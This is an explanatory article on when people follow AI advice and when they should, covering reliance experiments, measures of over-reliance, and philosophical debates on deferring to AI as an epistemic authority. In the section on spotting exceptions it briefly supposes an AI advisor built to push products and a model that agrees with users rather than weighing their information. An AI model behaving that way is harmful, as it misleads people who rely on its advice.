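# When people should follow AI advice, and when they do

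## Advice, reliance and what it means for reliance to be warranted

AI advice is an answer or action that an AI system recommends and a person is free to reject. That freedom distinguishes an advisor from a system that acts by itself. *Advice from artificial intelligence* (Baines, Dalal and colleagues, 2024) draws the same boundary, excluding even AI that acts on its own until a human overseer overrides it. Psychologists and computer scientists study, mostly by experiment, what people do with AI advice, while philosophers and decision theorists ask what people ought to do with it.

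In Connect Four, two players take turns dropping discs into an upright grid, and the first to line up four wins. A player plans to use the third column, but an AI recommends the fifth. She can't see far enough ahead to prove either move better, and she has to choose. In *When Do Humans Heed AI Agents' Advice?*, Dunning, Fischhoff and Davis (2024) put people in this position over ten games. Each participant proposed a move, saw the AI's recommendation, and then moved.

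AI systems are frequently observed to outperform people at decision tasks, according to Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) write in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people increasingly consult language models about decisions in health, education and their private lives.

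### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, a willingness to depend on the advisor, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on its advice. The player may think highly of the AI and still reject its advice, or she may distrust it and follow it anyway because she is short of time and has no better idea. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes the same distinction, which goes back at least to John Lee and Katrina See. In 2004, they defined trust in automation as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals under uncertainty and vulnerability.

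Researchers have not always distinguished trust from reliance. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) compares two experiments on whether explaining an AI's output makes people trust it more. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and explanations raised "trust", measured as the share of cases in which people followed the AI's advice. In the other, people studied an algorithm for university admissions, and explanations did not change "trust", measured by a questionnaire. The results may not conflict, because the first experiment measured reliance and the second measured trust.

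People's trust in a system doesn't always match how much they rely on it. Scharowski and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated some decision aids as more trustworthy than others but relied on all of them equally. Workload, self-confidence and the risks of the task also affect whether people follow advice, and Ibrahim and colleagues add curiosity about what the system can do and the wish to save time. Some philosophers argue that trust is the wrong word for machines altogether, because something that doesn't understand a person's vulnerability cannot betray her. Researchers can study reliance without settling that dispute, but to find out whether people follow AI advice, they have to observe what people do with it.

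### A good decision and a good outcome

Suppose the player knows from long experience that, when she and the AI disagree, the AI has the better move nine times in ten. She follows its advice to play the fifth column and loses, and a later analysis shows that the third would have won. The advice was wrong, but following it was still reasonable, because the AI's move is usually better when they disagree and she could not tell from the board that this case was an exception.

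Decision analysts consider it elementary that a decision should be judged by the stakes and the odds rather than by its outcome. "A decision is therefore a bet", wrote the psychologist Ward Edwards in 1984. Other people find this principle harder to apply. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students gave the decision an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician had the same information in both versions.

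That sample was tiny, and each student saw both versions, so some remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. The gap grew, with ratings of 1.81 after success and 0.45 after failure. It persisted even among participants who said that outcomes should not count, though most did not say this. When asked whether one ought to take the outcome into account, the four groups gave average answers between 4.1 and 4.5 out of 5.

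Baron and Hershey describe two legitimate ways to use outcomes when judging a decision. When a judge does not know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is some evidence that there were warning signs. And in a run of similar decisions, the decision-maker can learn about the odds from the results, as a player can learn how many red cards are in an unfamiliar deck by drawing from it repeatedly. So a Connect Four player who loses six times in a row on the AI's advice has good reason to trust it less when making her seventh decision, but the losses do not make her first six decisions foolish.

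Reliance can be judged by two standards. On an outcome-based standard, reliance is appropriate when the person follows correct advice and rejects incorrect advice, case by case. On an expectation-based standard, it is appropriate when it gives the best expected result on the information available. Reliance is warranted when following the advice is the reasonable choice given what the person knows or could know, which is much closer to the second standard. If a player never looks at the track record on her screen, it still counts as something she could know.

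### First answer, advice, final answer

To find out whether advice changed someone's mind, an experimenter has to know what the person thought beforehand. In the usual design, the participant therefore answers, sees the advice, and answers again. Psychologists call this the judge-advisor system. Janet Sniezek and Timothy Buckley introduced it to study advice between people, and AI researchers adopted it with an AI as the advisor. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, participants read a person's profile, made a yes-or-no prediction with a confidence rating, read an AI's prediction and its explanation, and then predicted again. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experimental papers, and in 20 of them people answer before they see the advice.

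Recording people's first answers before they see the advice helps researchers tell whether the advice led them to agree with the AI or whether they already agreed. In the experiment in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, participants' first answers already matched the AI's in 89% of the cases where the AI was right. Researchers can also compare what people did with the best anyone could have done by combining the first answer with the advice, as Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) did in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. However, this design is somewhat artificial, since many people outside the laboratory see the advice before they have formed any view.

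For choices between fixed options, the basic measure of reliance is the share of disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer. Suppose a participant makes 50 decisions, initially disagrees with the AI in 20, and switches in 12 of those. Her switching rate, or reliance level, is 12 out of 20, or 60%. Her final answers match the AI's in 42 cases, or 84%, but in 30 of those she agreed with the AI from the start. Leaving out these initial agreements loses little information. In a small pre-study for *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), none of the ten students changed an answer that the advice had confirmed, and the main experiment showed advice only when it contradicted the participant.

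Numerical estimates allow a finer measure, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone guesses that a jar holds 200 coins, is told 300 by an adviser, and changes her guess to 230. The weight she gave the advice is (230 − 200) / (300 − 200) = 0.3, meaning she moved three tenths of the way from her first estimate to the advice. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted it. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and negative if she moves away from the advice.

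*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon et al., 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering about 17,300 people. On average, participants moved their estimates 32% of the way toward the advice when the description of the advisor suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. Bailey and colleagues treat 50% as the rational benchmark because the average of two independent estimates is usually more accurate than either one. Psychologists call the shortfall from this benchmark egocentric discounting. The benchmark suits two estimators of about equal skill, but 50% is too little when the advisor is much better.

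People can give AI advice more weight than these averages. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports a forecasting experiment in which the weight on one AI advisor's advice was estimated at 0.65, with a wide uncertainty range of 0.42 to 0.79. This is a closely related statistic, the weight that best fits participants' final forecasts.

An average weight can also misrepresent how people use advice. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024) point out in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* that a person who ignores the advice 70% of the time and adopts it fully the other 30% has a mean weight of 0.3 without ever compromising. Their 89 participants, who estimated the mix of blue and orange dots on a screen with a machine's help, mostly did compromise. Love and colleagues call this shift towards the machine "trust", but it is reliance.

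### Too much, too little, and better together

Neither measure shows whether people were right to follow the advice. Two players might both switch to the AI's move in 80% of disagreements. If the AI's move is better in 95% of the first player's disagreements but only 30% of the second's, the first player switches a little too rarely and the second far too often. A high rate of following can reflect gullibility or good sense, so judging it requires a standard for what the person should have done.

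Over-reliance is following advice more than the standard requires, and under-reliance is following it less. Older research on automation used the words misuse and disuse. The trouble is that "the standard" varies, often without notice. Raees and Papangelis sort the studies in their review into three camps, all of which score people by whether the answers turned out correct, and which still disagree about what to call the same behaviour:

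| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | incorrect AI reliance | detrimental over-reliance |
| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance | incorrect self-reliance | detrimental self-reliance |
| wrong | right | right | appropriate reliance | correct AI reliance | beneficial over-reliance |
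| wrong | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | no label | detrimental reliance |

In the last row, a person was already wrong and the AI confirmed their answer. The traditional view counts this as over-reliance, while the appropriateness view excludes it because the advice changed nothing. This difference alone makes rates of over-reliance hard to compare across studies.

A deeper problem affects all three. If the player's advisor has the better move in 90 of every 100 disagreements and she always follows it, she over-relies ten times by an outcome-based standard. By an expectation-based standard she never does, provided that nothing available to her marked out those ten cases. If something did, such as a low confidence score or a kind of position that the AI is known to misread, she could have done better. She lacked discrimination, the ability to tell when the AI is the better guide and when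 it is not.

Discrimination also allows a person and an AI to do better together than the better of the two would alone, which researchers call complementarity or synergy. Suppose that in 100 yes-or-no decisions, both are right in 60, only the person in 10, only the AI in 20, and neither in 10. Alone, the person scores 70 and the AI 80. If the person switches to the AI's answer in a random half of the 30 disagreements, the pair's expected score is 75, which is better than the person's but worse than the AI's. Campagner and colleagues treat beating the person and beating the AI as separate conditions, and synergy requires both. To score above 80, the person has to correct more of the AI's errors than she wrongly overrules its correct answers. If she keeps her own answer in 8 of the 10 cases where only she is right, and switches in 16 of the 20 where only the AI is, the pair scores 84. The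 AI is right in 80% of all cases but in only two thirds of the disagreements, and the second figure is the one that matters to a person deciding whether to switch.

Complementarity is a demanding goal and an imperfect standard for judging reliance. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) object that it can be established only once the right answers are known, so it cannot guide someone who has to decide now. They also object that it is relative, since a human and an AI that both perform badly can achieve it by performing slightly less badly together, and that it ignores the time and effort the gain required. One can add that a lack of complementarity does not prove over-reliance. If the person in the example cannot tell the 10 cases from the 20, the best she can expect is 80, which she gets by always following the AI,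 without any complementarity.

We therefore need a separate account of what people should do. Philosophers debate whether a better judge's verdict should replace a person's own reasons (preemption) or be added to them. Decision theorists calculate which choice has the best expected result given the available information.

### Why so many studies use games

Applying any such standard requires knowing how good the advice was, which is often impossible in ordinary life but easier in games. In Connect Four, a computer can work out the best move from any position, so researchers can separately grade the player's first idea, the AI's recommendation and the final move. They can also set the advisor's skill. Dunning and colleagues gave their neural networks a low, medium or high amount of training, so they could see whether people adjusted to the quality of the advice. Some games already have AI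 players stronger than any human, which can serve as advisors. *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan et al., 2024) gave novice and experienced players advice drawn from one of these, Cicero, which plays Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals.

Paying participants for wins or points also helps. It gives them a reason to care and sets the goal they are supposed to pursue, so it is harder to explain away a strange choice by saying they had a different goal.

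Games differ in how many of these advantages they offer. In Diplomacy, the best move depends on what the other players will do, so no one can look it up. Outside games, there may be no right answer to check the advice against, as when someone asks an AI whether to leave a marriage. An outcome-based standard can't be applied in such cases, so whether following the advice was warranted has to depend on what the person had reason to believe about the advisor.

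## Philosophical accounts of deferring to AI

Most philosophical work on deferring to AI adapts an older debate about deferring to epistemic authorities, people much better placed than oneself to find out the truth about some subject, as a virologist is about a virus. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, remarks that someone who is right 80% of the time would not normally count as an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. Participants in the debate agree that an authority's opinion deserves special weight, but disagree about what a person should do with the reasons they already had.

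### Preemption and the track-record argument

Linda Zagzebski gave the strictest answer in a 2012 book, also called *Epistemic Authority*. Her preemption thesis, as quoted in Baril's review of the book, is that an authority's belief gives a person a reason that "replaces my other reasons" and "is not simply added to them". Zagzebski took the idea from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority and illustrated it with a driver at a red light. A driver who accepts the authority of the law knows that stopping may make her late and that running the light could get her a ticket, but neither plays any part in her decision to stop. Similarly, a patient who treats her doctor as an authority may remember her own theory about her symptoms, but she doesn't let it affect what she believes.

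Zagzebski (2014) argues in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* that a person should defer like this when she conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by working it out herself. She has to make that judgement beforehand, from what she knows, so preemption fits the expectation-based standard of reliance rather than the outcome-based one.

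The main support for preemption is Raz's track-record argument, which Lackey (2018) quotes at length in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*. If a person and an authority disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions and the authority is right on 80 of them, the person gets 80 right by always adopting its answer. If she gives the authority extra weight but still overrules it on 25 questions, without being able to tell which ones it got wrong, she can expect to get 60 of the other 75 right and 5 of the 25, or 65 in total. Any such mixture does worse than following the authority every time, because her accuracy matches the authority's only on the questions where she follows it and stays at its original, lower level on the rest.

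Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise, and the task is to predict the next flash. Rats always choose green, so they are right 75% of the time. People tend to predict green on 75% of trials and red on the rest, which makes them right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

Arnon Keren, who accepts preemption, doubts that this argument carries over from action to belief. An investor must either sell a share or keep it, but someone who disagrees with an authority can also suspend judgement, and she avoids errors by sometimes doing so. Zagzebski replies that the authority can suspend judgement too, so the person still does best by believing or suspending judgement as the authority does. She concedes that someone who cares more about avoiding false beliefs than gaining true ones might suspend judgement more often. Keren's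 point matters less for advice about what to do, since a Connect Four player, for example, has to drop a disc somewhere on her turn.

### Keeping one's own reasons

The rival position is the total evidence view, on which a person should weigh an authority's verdict as one strong reason together with everything else she knows. Its defenders include Jennifer Lackey, Christoph Jäger and Katherine Dormandy, though they do not all reject preemption to the same degree.

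Their case starts with a gap in the track-record argument. Raz assumed that the person has no other relevant information, so she can't tell in which disagreements she is likely to be right. Lackey points out that even with that assumption, the argument only supports always following the authority, not replacing one's own reasons. Someone who treats the authority's word as one reason among many, but one strong enough to always outweigh the others, ends up with the same record as someone who replaces her own reasons with it. An experimenter who saw only their final answers could not tell the two people apart.

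Lackey also denies that always following the authority is the best policy. She thinks people would do better to follow it except when they know it is wrong or when what it tells them is highly doubtful. But people can't always distinguish knowing that an authority is wrong from merely feeling sure of it, so in practice they would overrule it when they felt sure. In the example of the 100 disagreements, that raises the person's score above 80 only if she is right in more than half of the cases where she overrules. Experiments are needed to find out whether people's feelings of certainty discriminate that well.

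Lackey's other objections don't depend on track records. Suppose a churchgoer regards her pastor as a moral authority, and he tells her that women are morally inferior to men. If his word replaces all her other evidence about men and women, it is hard to see how she could even find the claim absurd. Zagzebski replies to a similar case, in which a doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour. The patient trusts the doctor's guidance less than her own belief that this is too many pills, so the doctor stops being an authority for her. Lackey answers that the patient is weighing evidence when she makes this comparison. In Lackey's own model, an expert is an advisor, like an expert witness whose testimony jurors consider along with the rest of the case. Her 2016 paper *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* concludes that nobody should ever believe preemptively.

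Preemption also has an odd consequence when the person and the authority agree. Dormandy, whose argument Jäger sets out, compares two situations. In one, a person's only reason to believe *p* is that an authority believes it. In the other, she also has a good reason of her own. Provided the two reasons are consistent and logically independent, and neither makes the other less likely, Dormandy argues that *p* is more probable in the second situation:

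Pr(*p* | authority's belief and own reason) > Pr(*p* | authority's belief alone)

Suppose a yes-or-no question starts at even odds, an authority is right 80% of the time and a layperson is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent and they give the same answer, the probability that it is correct is (0.8 × 0.7) / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3), or about 90%. A preemptionist layperson would stay at 80%. Preemptionists answer that adding her own reason counts it twice, since the authority has probably considered it already. That objection is fair when her view comes from the same evidence as the authority's, in which case the gain shrinks or disappears, but it doesn't hold in general. The difference can affect decisions, since someone who is 90% confident may reasonably skip a further test that someone who is 80% confident would want.

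Jäger adds that authorities may not know what the layperson knows. He retells a story from the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a flight at 9,500 feet. The instructor called it nonsense, told him 5,500 would do, gave him a different route and walked off without explaining. Bocheński obeyed, but he had no way to know whether the instructor had considered his reasons. An authority can also offer more than correct answers. Jäger describes "Socratic" authorities, who help people see how the reasons on each side fit together, and a student who puts her own reasons aside can't learn where they went wrong. Still, he allows that preemption may be appropriate for someone who is clueless about a subject and knows that the authority is highly reliable. Many people who consult an AI are in that position.

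### Whether an AI can be an authority

In Zagzebski's theory, thermometers and satellite navigation systems are authorities, though of a weaker kind than people, because trust between two people adds something that instruments do not provide. Systems that answer questions as an expert would are harder cases.

Rico Hauswald assessed the arguments on both sides in a 2025 article on what he calls artificial epistemic authorities. If an authority must have beliefs and communicate reasons for them, AI systems may not qualify. Hauswald's account of authority is functional, so what matters is being in a better position to provide reliable knowledge. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) builds on this account and argues that some systems already meet this requirement in narrow areas, where they make fewer errors than human experts and find patterns in large datasets that nobody could find unaided.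 Their opacity doesn't disqualify them, since patients usually can't follow their doctors' reasoning either.

Ferrario and co-authors argue in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack, however accurate their predictions are, so accuracy alone obliges nobody to rely on a system. On their view, a person who has made an AI system properly her own can form a hybrid agent with it, and this hybrid can be both an expert and an authority. Majszak and Sartori, in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* (2026), defend the comparison between AI and experts against a different critic, but their point also applies to Ferrario and co-authors' argument. They explain that the comparison is meant to show that AI can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, which it could be without being an expert.

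An AI system's reliability seems to matter more than its understanding to someone deciding whether to act on its advice. A thermometer doesn't understand heat, but that would be a foolish reason to overrule it. Understanding may still matter indirectly, if systems without it fail more often on unfamiliar problems. But a person can find out how often a system fails on such problems without first deciding whether it understands anything.

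Another objection is that large language models cannot be epistemic authorities because they cannot take responsibility for what they produce or answer for it. Mizrahi (2025) argues this in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*. In philosophy, "bullshit" is a technical term for talk produced without concern for whether it is true. Hauswald replies in *Why Shouldn't There be Reliable "Bullshit Machines"?* that a system might have no concern for truth and still be right nearly all the time.

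In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and colleagues (2025) take a position close to Mizrahi's but allow an exception. They argue that a machine's outputs can justify belief or action only if one or more people accept responsibility for them. A hospital that vouches for its diagnostic software could meet this condition, while an anonymous chatbot might not. The condition looks too strong as a general rule. If a system has been right in 990 of its last 1,000 comparable cases, that record supports its next answer whether or not anyone accepts responsibility for it. Without such a record, though, it matters that somebody will suffer for a wrong answer, because that gives them a motive to prevent it.

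The thesis *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026) suggests avoiding the dispute about definitions by treating AI systems *as if* they were human testifiers, as scientists use a model, and then asking what people should do with their testimony. Philosophers can then study when people should defer to AI systems without settling whether the systems really are authorities.

### Lange's rule for deferring to AI

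Lange first formulates AI preemptionism, the view that users should let the output of a recognised artificial authority, within its domain, replace their own reasons for and against a proposition. This view is somewhat more appealing for machines than for human authorities, because machines don't get tired and can improve much faster than a person can. Lange adds that machines work free of social and economic pressure, although the companies that build them do not.

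Lange still rejects AI preemptionism, because he thinks three familiar objections to preemption become stronger when the authority is an AI. One is that people will defer uncritically. Any authority can miss something the layperson knows, but users may assume that an opaque and usually correct system has already taken their reasons into account. Lange thinks they would notice a human expert's fallibility more easily. He offers no experiment to support this psychological prediction. The studies of egocentric discounting show that people often give advice less weight than it deserves, so deferring too little is just as real a possibility.

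Another problem is entrenchment. Lackey argued that someone raised among white supremacists could conscientiously judge their leaders to be authorities and would then have no way to correct the mistake. Jäger replies that such leaders are not authorities on any definition that requires authorities to know better, but he admits that this does not help someone who has picked the wrong ones. Lange worries that AI systems make such mistakes harder to notice, because they can also select what people read and lack the usual signs of failure, such as hesitation or self-doubt. The point about missing signs fits older systems better than those that report a confidence level or write out their reasoning. Even so, a confidence level helps only if it is accurate, and a user who already trusts the wrong system is badly placed to check.

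Lange's remaining worry is that people lose their own basis for belief. A doctor who replaces her diagnosis with an AI's may not know which features of the scan led to the AI's diagnosis. She would then have given up reasons she understood without getting any in return. If a human colleague had overruled her, she could have reconstructed some of the colleague's thinking. The objection is strongest against systems that give only a diagnosis, and weaker against those that also give reasons she can check against the scan.

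Lange's alternative is a total evidence view of AI deference, in which the output contributes to the user's reasons without replacing them. He turns this into a rule. The user defers to an artificial authority by default, but withholds or reconsiders her deference if any of four conditions holds:

- **Domain mismatch:** the question lies outside the domain in which the system has a validated record.
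- **Reliability undermining:** there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- **Conflicting authority:** a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- **Novel evidence:** the user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

None of the conditions holds for the Connect Four player who wants the third column when the AI recommends the fifth. The board is an ordinary one, she has seen no sign that the AI is unreliable, no other strong player contradicts it, and everything relevant is on the grid. She should therefore play the fifth column, however good her case for the third looked to her. A preemptionist would have told her to do the same.

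The two sides agree more once preemptionists specify when preemption stops applying. They claim only that an authority preempts within its domain, and a system with recurring errors no longer meets Zagzebski's condition that following it is the better route to the truth. Thomas Grundmann argues in *Preemptive Authority* that laypeople can reject some outrageous expert judgements without abandoning preemption. According to Jäger, the grounds Grundmann allows include disagreement from other authorities, logical mistakes and conflicts with what is known in other fields. Preemptionists also have a counterpart to Lange's condition about novel evidence. Constantin and Grundmann, in a paper also titled *Epistemic Authority*, defend a limited preemption on the ground that an authority's belief usually results from a superior evaluation of the layperson's own evidence. This reason doesn't apply if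 the authority never had that evidence.

Lackey thinks concessions of this kind give up preemption, because someone who weighs evidence would also follow an authority except when there is strong evidence against it. But a weigher who defers whenever no exception applies also does just what a preemptionist would do, so preemption with defeaters and Lange's default with exceptions are very nearly the same as rules for action. Hexsel's *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* defends a version of preemption that permits disagreement in a limited range of cases, which is compatible with most of Lange's list. Grundmann's *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking* (2026) likewise tries to take the authority of experts seriously without exempting it from scrutiny by laypeople.

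Some differences remain. Someone who still weighs her own reasons can be more confident when the AI agrees with her, and she has more to fall back on if it later proves unreliable. Lange also expects his rule to protect human expertise, since professionals who must watch for exceptions have to stay engaged. But the rule does not ensure this, because a radiologist who finds no exception in 19 scans out of 20 gets little practice at overruling the software, even if she looks for exceptions every time.

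### Spotting the exceptions

If whether people should defer to AI depends mostly on the exceptions, it matters whether an ordinary user can recognise them. *Experts & AI systems, explanation & trust*, a Cambridge dissertation, notes that a patient who hears her physician's full reasoning probably lacks the expertise to see whether it supports the conclusion. A user who reads an AI's explanation has the same problem. Lackey suggests that laypeople can judge experts by how clearly they explain things and how well they listen, but these are poor guides to a language model's reliability, because it can give clear, patient answers that are wrong.

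If a system has a narrow, published purpose, users can easily tell when a question falls outside it. A general-purpose chatbot has no such boundary, so a user who asks about tax law and then about a rash isn't warned that she has moved from a subject where the chatbot is reliable to one where it isn't.

Detecting that an advisor is unreliable takes more cases than most people see. Suppose a user can check ten of an advisor's answers. An advisor that is right 90% of the time will make one mistake on average, and one that is right 70% of the time will make three. But the worse advisor has about a 15% chance of making at most one mistake in ten and so looking as good as the better one. A bias that affects only certain groups of patients or applicants would be even harder for any one of them to detect. Companies, regulators and researchers with thousands of cases can find such patterns, so individuals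 usually have to get this evidence from them.

People can now easily get a second opinion by asking another AI, but it is much harder to establish whether the second system is about as reliable as the first. A person who keeps asking other systems will eventually find one that disagrees. Agreement between systems can also mislead, because two models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes.

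Users are best placed to recognise novel evidence, because they know what they have told the system. Suppose an AI classifies a photograph of a mole as harmless, but the patient knows that the mole has doubled in size within a month, which a single photograph can't show. Lange's condition clearly applies. Read literally, though, it would also apply if she only had a bad feeling that the AI didn't know about, and almost everyone has some reason the AI plausibly did not consider. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, gives a useful test. When deferring completely to an advisor's judgement, a person should believe what she expects the advisor would believe if it had her extra evidence. A dermatologist would probably change the verdict after learning of the rapid growth, but not after learning of the bad feeling.

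With many AI systems, the patient doesn't have to guess, because she can add the information and ask again, as Lange recommends. This gives them an advantage over Bocheński's flight instructor. Asking again works less well with a model that tends to agree with its users, since the answer may change in response to her apparent worry rather than the information she added.

Someone could also exploit a rule of default deference. In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, Lackey argues that experts who prey on those who trust them are a problem even for the newer, modified versions of preemption. Lange's exceptions give limited protection against an AI advisor built to sell a product if it is accurate about everything else. Its general record would be excellent, and the user would see no recurring errors until after she had made several unnecessary purchases.

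Lange thinks that few current systems easily qualify as artificial authorities. To qualify, a system would need sustained accuracy in its domain, a mechanism for continuing checks and a way for users to notice when an exception applies. He regards clinically validated medical imaging systems as among the closest. A more capable model does not automatically qualify, because greater accuracy meets only part of this requirement. Many people consult systems that nobody has validated for their question but that are still more likely to be right than they are. Lange considers it reasonable to distrust a system that hasn't met the conditions, but on an expectation-based standard it can still be reasonable to follow one if the alternative is a guess. How much better the AI must be before a person's own estimate deserves no weight is a question for decision theory.

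### Reliability without transparency

Every account of deference to AI has to deal with opacity, because nobody can check all the steps by which a modern AI system reaches an answer. In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed computational reliabilism as a way around this problem. Schmidt and Blatt explain and revise the theory in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (2026). Its core claim is that a person's belief is justified if it results from a reliable computational process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones in the relevant contexts. The person does not need to know how the process works, just as she can rely on her eyesight without knowing any optics.

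The idea comes from process reliabilism, a theory of knowledge associated with Alvin Goldman. In its pure form, a belief can be justified even if nobody has any idea that the process behind it is reliable. That would be too weak for warranted reliance, which depends on what the person knows or could know. Two patients might have identical evidence about two diagnostic apps, one of which happens to be reliable and the other not. Only the first patient's belief would be justified in Goldman's sense, yet it would be strange to call the second less reasonable. Durán and Formanek therefore also ask for reasons to think that the process is reliable, and they name four sources of such reasons:

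- verification and validation, which means checking that the software does what its designers intended and that its results match the world
- robustness analysis, or testing whether results hold up when inputs and assumptions change
- the history of successful and unsuccessful uses
- expert knowledge

None of them requires a full explanation of a particular output. Schmidt and Blatt partly accept this, but they doubt it is enough in every sensitive use, and they think Durán and Formanek attributed reliability to the wrong thing.

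The process of forming a belief from an AI's output includes the person who reads it. Schmidt and Blatt give the example of a rescue robot that police could use to explore a building where someone may have made a dirty bomb. The robot's screen labels an object "door, 100%". A novice may conclude that the object is certainly a door, while a developer who knows the system's limits will be more careful. One person's way of forming beliefs from the same computation may therefore be reliable while the other's is not. So testing the software alone doesn't establish whether people who use it will end up with true beliefs. Ferrario and co-authors reach a similar conclusion by a different route when they assign expertise to the person and the AI together.

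Schmidt and Blatt also argue that the required level of reliability should rise with the stakes. They borrow a well-known example about a bank. Someone sees a long queue on Friday and drives home, remembering that the bank opens on Saturdays. If a late deposit would cost her a small fine, she seems to know that the bank will be open. If a late deposit would be disastrous, she ought to check the hours first, although her evidence is the same. Philosophers dispute whether stakes affect knowledge or only what it is sensible to do.

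The dispute matters little for reliance, but the principle needs a qualification. High stakes are a good reason to check further when possible, and to be more wary of whichever error would do more harm, but they are not in themselves a reason to prefer one's own judgement. If a patient must choose between two treatments tonight, and her AI advisor is right more often than she is, ignoring its advice because her life is at risk doesn't improve her chances.

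Most users can't assess reliability by themselves, whatever the stakes. Schmidt and Blatt assign much of this work to certifiers, institutions that test systems against recognised standards. Experts and the public would monitor the certifiers. Developers would have to give certifiers a "construction model", a document listing the system's main components and design choices, the problems they foresee in use, and what they have done about them. This brings back some of the transparency that computational reliabilism was meant to make unnecessary. Users would also have to judge the certifier instead of the AI. Schmidt and Blatt think people in liberal democracies can usually do this with good reason, because free speech allows others to expose misconduct.

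The rescue robot draws a map of radiation, but the map is currently designed for radiation from solid objects and can miss alpha or beta rays masked by gamma rays. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that certification has to cover the officers' training as well as the software. If only the map were certified, an officer without that training might enter a contaminated laboratory because the map shows no radiation.

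## The decision-theoretic standard for following advice

An officer may know from a certificate how often a system is right, but she still has to decide how to use its next recommendation. Most experimenters would judge her choice by its actual outcome, while decision theorists favour judging it by the outcome she could expect when she made it.

### Scoring people by whether the AI was right

According to Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), a person who is to complement an AI has to follow its recommendations if and only if they are correct. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes this behaviour as the ideal.

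Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, built a measure on this idea that many later studies adopted. They count only the cases in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's, and calculate two rates:

relative AI reliance = switches to correct advice / cases where only the AI was right

relative self-reliance = refusals of wrong advice / cases where only the person was right

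A perfect score is 1 on both. Schemmer and colleagues expect nobody to reach it in practice, because some AI errors follow no pattern a person could detect.

Schemmer and colleagues tried the measure on 200 people, each of whom judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was 86% accurate in general, but they picked the reviews so that it was right on half of them. Participants who saw only the AI's verdict had a relative AI reliance of 29.6% and a relative self-reliance of 71.9%. Schemmer and colleagues interpreted the first figure as severe under-reliance and the second as a good ability to recognise wrong advice.

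Both readings are doubtful. A relative self-reliance of 71.9% means that people switched to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost as often as they switched to correct advice, so they barely distinguished good advice from bad. They also had little reason to follow the AI more. On these reviews people were right 55.5% of the time without help, and the AI was right 50% of the time. Exactly one side is right in a disagreement over a yes-or-no question, so people must have been right in slightly more of the disagreements than the AI was. Someone who couldn't tell good advice from bad would have done best by never switching. Participants' accuracy fell to 53.9% after they saw the advice.

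A second group also saw which words had influenced the AI. They switched to correct advice 38.9% of the time and to wrong advice 30.6% of the time. This gap was wider, but the increase in switching to correct advice was only just statistically significant.

Schemmer and colleagues accept the principle behind this criticism. They write that if an AI's errors are random, people should always follow it when it performs better than they do and never when it performs worse. They designed their measure for tasks where some errors are systematic and a person might learn to spot them. But the measure gives a missed error the same score whether or not anyone could have spotted it.

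### Three views with a shared assumption

The 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used three views of reliance, all based on outcomes. Ten used the traditional view, ten used the appropriateness view, which comes from Schemmer and colleagues, and two used the dominance view. Under the dominance view, reliance is judged by whether the AI's influence made a person's decision better or worse. Researchers apply this view mostly to high-stakes work such as medicine.

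Raees and Papangelis call reliance inappropriate even when users do better by accepting everything a more accurate system recommends, because these users are "merely complying with the system". This seems wrong if the users cannot spot the system's errors. Accepting everything is then their best option, because being more selective would lower their score.

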